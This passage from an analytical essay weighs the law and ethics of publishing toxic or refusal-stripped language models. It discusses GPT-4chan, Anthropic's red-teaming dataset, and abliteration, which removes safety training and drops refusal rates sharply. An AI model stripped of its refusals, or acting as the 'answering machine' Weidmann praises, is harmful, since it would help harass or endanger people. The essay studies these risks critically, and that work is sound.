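Australia regulates the hosts directly. Its standards require sites that distribute models to set and enforce rules against child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material, and to respond to reports, according to *Log 200 Document Set* (2026) from eSafety, the country's online safety regulator. After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms to require everyone who uploads a model to take steps to reduce the risk of such misuse. eSafety says the company could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it fails to enforce those terms. This is good evidence that a government can change a foreign host's rules, but the new duty does not mention harassment.

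The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that train them. It exempts models under free and open licences from some of the paperwork, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A model with eight billion weights that a hobbyist has fine-tuned is very unlikely to be that powerful. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules only to sites with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users worldwide, according to Huang, so it is probably well below the threshold, though it still has to enforce its own terms fairly.

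The United States appears to have no general federal law on publishing open weights. Its Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images that people post without consent, including AI-generated ones, but does not cover abusive text or the models that produce it.

No law in these places appears to forbid publishing a text model simply because it is good at harassment. European data protection law might apply if the author had trained the model on one victim's details, because the law covers information about an identifiable person even when the information is false. The law would be harder to apply to a model that is abusive to people in general.

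Lawmakers could not easily fill this gap by copying the rules on child abuse images. A law can define a forbidden tool by the images it produces because those images are illegal whoever receives them. But whether a message counts as harassment usually depends on who sends it, who receives it and how often. In England, for example, harassment normally requires a course of conduct, which means at least two incidents if there is a single victim. A law against harassment models would therefore have to rely mainly on the author's purpose, which hosts already find hard to judge.

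## Weighing added harm against research value

Because the law mostly leaves text models alone, authors and hosts have to decide for themselves whether everyone should have access to a toxic language model or an easy way of making one. The case against open publication has three premises:

1. It lets some people build abusive bots who otherwise would not.
2. Some of those people will use the bots on others.
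3. The research that only open publication makes possible is worth less than the harm they do.

The case for open publication also has three:

1. The help to abusers is negligible, because they already have equivalent tools.
2. Openness spreads defences and lets outsiders check what researchers and companies say.
3. Restriction concentrates power in the people who hold the models and decide who else may use them.

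The case against publishing fails if any one of its premises is false. The case for publishing is less demanding, because if the help to abusers really is negligible, even a small research benefit justifies publishing and the other two premises hardly matter.

### Testing the premises

Whether publication leads more people to build abusive bots depends on what is released. The first easy tool for removing a model's refusals probably let many people do something they could not have done before, but another uncensored copy of a popular model probably helps hardly anyone. A randomised trial could determine whether a particular release has this effect.

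The second premise is about the newcomers, and the recorded cases provide little evidence about them. Florence was determined enough to harass women for years without a chatbot. Someone who builds a bot only because it has become easy may be less persistent, and may not want to harass anyone. Most of the chat-character makers whom Graphika studied wanted sexual role-play, not hate speech. The operator of a hosted uncensored model could count how many users ask for hostile messages to a real, named person. That count would probably be too low, since people who plan to harass somebody tend to avoid services that can monitor them, but it would be better than having no figure, as is the case now.

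The third premise requires a comparison between open publication and the best restricted alternative. If *U* is the added harm and *B* the research benefit, the case against needs

*U*(open) − *U*(restricted) > *B*(open) − *B*(restricted).

The invented harassment model from earlier would add 1,020 victims a year if anyone could download it. Suppose its author instead gives it to only 20 researchers, who together have a 2% chance of leaking it. If a leak does as much harm as an open release, the expected number of added victims is about 20 a year. Open release therefore adds about 1,000 more victims a year than restricted access, and its only added research benefit is the work those 20 researchers could not have done. If similar models were already easy to download, the difference would be about 100 victims a year.

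The research may also reduce the number of victims by leading to better defences. In the same example, bots harass 2,550 people a year without the release and 3,570 with it. A defence developed from the release would have to protect 29% of the 3,570 to cancel the added harm. If similar models were already available, it would have to protect just under 4% of the people harassed.

The third premise is fairly strong for finished toxic models, since researchers could have done all the main kinds of work on toxicity without someone else's weights. It is much weaker for datasets such as ToxiGen, and weaker still for ordinary open-weight models. Anyone who screens requests for access could test it further by recording who applied, who gave up and what they had hoped to do. If serious projects regularly fell through, the case for restriction would be much weaker.

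Most arguments about concentrated power concern general-purpose models. In July 2026, after reports that the Trump administration was considering a ban on using Chinese open models in the United States, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter defending open weights. He argued that they let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Each side's position suits its business, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open ones.

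Huang's argument applies only weakly to a model built to harass people, because start-ups and universities don't need one and withholding it gives hardly any power over them. The worry is more serious when a host has to choose who gets access. Kilcher worked outside any institution, so a rule requiring a university address would have excluded him along with the abusers. A host could check for this bias by comparing its acceptance rates for independent and university applicants with similar projects.

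### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a software flaw often makes people safer. The maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Hackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed their case for openness from software security without checking whether the same conditions hold in AI.

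One example is Grover, a model that a team at the University of Washington built to write fake news so that others could study the threat and learn to detect it. The team published the code, at first gave the larger model weights only to researchers who emailed, and released them to everyone several months later. The team argued that malicious people could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Both are standard arguments for publishing software flaws.

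Shevlane and Dafoe list factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. A publication does little for attackers who would have worked out the same thing themselves or learned it from one another, or for those who lack the skill to apply it. It most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. In the invented example, these are mainly the hobbyists, who account for 800 of the 1,020 added victims.

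Different parts of a publication help different groups of people. Shevlane and Dafoe think that model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model themselves. But the weights of a toxic model mostly reduce the skill people need rather than the money, so they are useful to less skilled people than that account would suggest.

Publication helps defenders if they learn something new from it and more people start working on a solution. But there also has to be an effective solution that people can put into practice. Publishing a harassment bot meets few of these conditions. Platforms have known about abusive bots for years, so they learn little from another demonstration. The largest platforms employ AI researchers who can build abusive models for their own tests. Volunteer moderators of a small forum have no such help, but a published detector would be much more useful to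 them than a toxic model.

The usual remedy for harassment is moderation, which is much weaker than a patch is for a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which nobody would want to eliminate. Harassment similarly exploits strangers' ability to write to one another, which is the reason forums exist. Moderators therefore have to judge messages one at a time, and the work never ends. They remove some acceptable messages and miss some abusive ones, and victims sometimes leave the site to escape the harassment.

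Some defences are closer to a software patch. For example, when a platform changes its limits on new accounts, the change affects every bot at once, whatever model it runs on. But the platform can learn almost nothing about where to set those limits from a toxic model's weights. It would learn more from a record of how a bot behaved and how long users took to notice it, such as the logs that Kilcher withheld.

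Published models can help with detection, though abusers can learn from detectors too. The Grover team screened the model's articles with a detector and found that those that got past it were harder to catch afterwards, unless they trained the detector on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. A platform with a perfect detector of machine-written text would still have to decide which of those texts were abusive, and to use it on private messages, the platform would have to scan everyone's messages.

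Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of AI cases, publication helps misuse more than it helps protection. Publishing an easy-to-use harassment model is probably one of those cases. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, so a publication that helps misuse more than protection may still be worthwhile.

Their most demanding proposal is that authors should ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, or that the literature already contains most of it. Authors should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This addresses the problem that each release in a long series can look harmless on its own. The drawback is that an author who holds back while everyone else publishes loses the research benefit without protecting anyone.

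The proposal makes more sense for future releases than for past ones. Each author has some influence over what researchers come to regard as normal, which partly determines whether others publish next year. But people have already downloaded thousands of uncensored models, which no author can change, and it would be odd to ignore those models when estimating what one more would add.

### The unilateralist's curse

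Suppose that 20 groups could each release the same harmful model. All of them want to do good, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

So one of the groups will probably release the model, even though each group is right 95% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse* (*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, 2016). When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, the action happens more often than it should. To bring the overall chance of release back down to 5%, each group would have to be wrong only about once in 390 times.

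Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse in auctions. The winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the group that publishes is likely to have underestimated the harm most.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages acting alone. A group that is the only one willing to publish would treat the others' restraint as evidence that it has made a mistake. A student in Munich who rebuilt GPT-2 held the model back after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University also rebuilt it but published their version, after which everyone else's restraint achieved much less. One of the Brown students, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was holding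 its model back for several months.

The 64% figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Researchers read the same papers and may all believe the same bad argument. If they always made the same mistakes together, the chance of release would fall to 5%, but asking one another for advice would no longer catch the error.

It can also be a mistake to assume that groups that didn't release something decided against it. The other 19 groups may never have considered the release, or may have lacked the time to prepare it. Nobody is known to have examined and rejected a plan like Kilcher's before he carried it out, so he could have learned little from no one else having done it. The principle works best when groups have discussed the question, as the student in Munich did.

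Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of 20 groups had a 5% chance of wrongly judging a useful dataset dangerous, and any of them could block it, the chance of losing it would again be 64%. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay replying to the idea, takes a much more favorable view of people who act alone. It observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

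That may well be right about research in general, where one stubborn person can publish a result that a cautious majority would have withheld. Model weights are different because a release is permanent, while an author who wrongly withholds a model can still release it later. Before releasing the first model of its kind, an author therefore has good reason to ask a few informed people and take their objections seriously. Withholding a model that closely resembles a hundred others would prevent little harm.

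### Anthropic's red-teaming dataset

In 2022 Anthropic had to decide whether to publish 38,961 successful and failed attempts to make its models behave badly. It had paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to the models and try to get harmful replies. This is a form of *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its faults before somebody else does. In a labelled sample of the attempts, discrimination, hate speech, and bullying and harassment were among the five most common subjects. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the results and the decision.

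Anthropic's appendix lists the reasons for and against releasing the data, something few publishers of risky material have done. In favor of release, other researchers could use the conversations to build classifiers, automate red teaming and study how attacks work. An earlier public collection of about 5,000 such conversations had already proved useful, and Anthropic's was larger and covered more capable models. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold, so few other groups could have afforded to make their own.

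On the other hand, people could use the data to train harmful models on purpose. The conversations might also reveal weaknesses in systems already in use, upset readers, or contain personal information. Anthropic also listed the risk of bad press if somebody picked out the nastiest examples, which was candid because that is a risk to the company rather than the public.

Anthropic could reduce some of these risks before release. The workers had made 916 attempts to get personal details, such as addresses, out of the models. Many of the details in the replies seemed invented, but staff could not be sure about all of them, so they wrote a program to find anything that looked like personal information and removed every match.

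Ganguli and colleagues consulted academic experts and a representative from each of three companies deploying language models. Those consulted generally thought that releasing the data would do more good than harm. Percy Liang, a leading critic of GPT-4chan's deployment, commented on drafts of the paper. But the three companies stood to gain from free safety data, and none of these people represented those whom a harmful model might target. Ganguli and colleagues admitted that they had probably missed important views, including the public's. They wrote that they had made the decision "in a vacuum" and would have preferred a neutral forum.

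A footnote to the warning about harmful models describes GPT-4chan as proof that an independent developer can fairly easily make one from public data. This supports both sides. The danger was real, since somebody had made such a model only a few months earlier. But anyone who wanted an abusive model already had the /pol/ posts to train it on, and would have gained little from 38,961 conversations in which a model often refused requests.

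Anthropic's decision to release the dataset looks right because researchers needed the parts that were expensive to produce, which were the varied attacks and the careful ratings of how well they worked. An abuser needs very little data and has no use for ratings. Anthropic also kept the models private. Its reasoning would have been harder to defend if the release had included a model that anyone could run.

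### Publishing ways to remove refusals

Arditi's 2024 research, which led to abliteration, was more useful to both developers and abusers. It showed developers something they needed to know, that their safety training was much easier to undo than it looked, but it also gave abusers an easy way to undo it.

Defenders have made some use of the method. In September 2026 Anthropic used it to test GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to Wright, the original model scored about 90% on three public tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests. After the alteration, it scored 3%, 2% and 12%, with no significant loss of ability. In the same month, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published a defence that made such alterations fail much more often in their own tests (Voss, 2026, *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks*). Supporters of openness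 predict this pattern, but it took two years, and the defence does not protect models that people have already downloaded without it.

Arditi's remark that he feels "a bit torn" seems reasonable given that record. His position is hard to turn into a rule because neither the paper's value nor its consequences were fully clear when he published it.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose death the Free Press Journal (2026) reported in early December, was not conflicted about making the method much easier to apply. He called the safety training that his tool removed "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that the tool "turns a model into an answering machine". In the NPR report that WYSU published, he argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, existing power structures would become permanent.

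Weidmann had a point that a few companies decide what models may discuss for very large numbers of people, and their filters sometimes block legitimate work. But his argument about power is weaker for harassment than for most other uses. In cybersecurity, a defender can use the same unrestricted model as the attacker to find and repair flaws, but a woman whose former partner has built a bot to torment her gains nothing from having such a model herself.

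Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, also questioned the idea that these models only answer. He told NPR that what worried him most was that some of them cheerfully encourage a user who proposes something violent. He was thinking of people with no other social contact, whom such a model might lead further.

Alan Woodward, discussing cyberattacks, objected to mass distribution on Hugging Face, which he called "a natural magnet for the bad guys", but not to the research. A person could accept Arditi's paper, dislike Weidmann's tool and still think that the finished models on Hugging Face do the most to attract casual abusers. Someone who cares mainly about the long run might consider the tool worse because it will outlast any one model.

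People with much less skill can use the tool than can use Anthropic's dataset, and the tool adds less research value beyond the paper. Researchers who already understood the method could apply it themselves, though the tool saves them time. Weidmann claims that most of the demand was for legitimate research, but a survey of users would not be a reliable check, because most of those who responded would be people with nothing to hide.

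### Who bears the harm and who gets the benefit

Comparing total harm with total benefit hides the fact that they fall on different people. Whoever publishes a toxic model gets citations, views or reputation. Users get a model that does what they ask, and the host gets traffic. The people a bot harasses get none of these benefits, had no say in the decision to publish, and may never learn that a published model was involved.

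Research on toxic models can eventually benefit the people those models harm. Minority groups receive a lot of online hatred, and they stand to gain most from detectors that recognise it. But they are also the people whose harmless posts a poor detector removes, and the benefit comes years after the release, if at all. A better detector that protects someone else later does not make up for the harassment a victim suffers now.

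The research can also harm the people who take part in it. Anthropic warned its crowdworkers about the content and let them choose subjects they could tolerate. It also paid a smaller group to review finished conversations, and surveyed them about how the work made them feel. On a scale from 0 to 4, "upset" averaged 0.31 and "attentive" 1.73. Only 15 people answered, and anyone who found the work distressing could have left before the survey. Unlike a bot's targets, though, these workers had agreed to take part, were paid for their time and could stop.

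The difference in consent is a reason to give harm to bystanders more weight than an equal benefit to users. That weight must have a limit, because otherwise nobody could publish anything that a stranger might misuse, including most of the research on preventing abuse. An author should therefore look for a restricted release that keeps most of the benefit, even if the expected harm looks modest. Before deciding, the author should also consult people who moderate forums or support victims of stalking, as well as other AI researchers.

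### How far a publisher answers for what strangers do

A person who uses a model to harass somebody has chosen to do it and is fully to blame. The model's publisher may also be to blame, though some publishers infer otherwise from the user's guilt. One person's full blame does not rule out another's. If a shopkeeper sells a knife to a man who has just said whom he means to stab, the shopkeeper is at fault too, and the man is no less guilty.

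Most publishers of models do not know who will download their work. Their responsibility for abuse is greater if they could easily have foreseen it, if the work has few other uses, and if a simple precaution would have prevented much of the harm. It is smaller if abusers already had something just as good. By these standards, the team that collected the /pol/ posts bears little responsibility. Kilcher bears more, because he foresaw the hate speech and could easily have restricted access to the weights.

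Someone who fine-tuned a model to harass named people and released it publicly would be much further along the same scale. The usual defence, that a model is only a tool, would be weak because the author would have chosen what the tool was for. The defence is stronger for a general-purpose model, which most people use for ordinary things. Weidmann's tool is somewhere in between. Removing refusals has legitimate uses, but by design it makes a model answer requests that its developer thought harmful, rightly or wrongly.

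Publishers also tend to treat good and bad uses differently. Kilcher and his supporters counted the research that strangers might do with GPT-4chan as a reason for releasing it. If that research counts in favor of release, the harassment that other strangers might commit with the model should count against it, even though the publisher wants only the research.

Sometimes nobody intends the harm. Shevlane and Dafoe mention a text generator that produces racist or otherwise offensive text because of a flaw in its training, and suggest that its makers could delay publication until they have fixed it. The operator of MJ Rathbun appears to have been careless rather than malicious, if his account is true. In such cases the publisher can do more to prevent harm than in a case like Florence's, because a careless user will generally keep the safeguards that come with the software, while a stalker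 will remove them.

After release, authors can still stop promoting a model that people are abusing, refuse to help users who describe a target, and answer questions from a platform or the police about what the model's output looks like. These steps can't bring back copies that people already have, but they take very little effort. An author who declines to take them is making a new choice, knowing more than they did at release.
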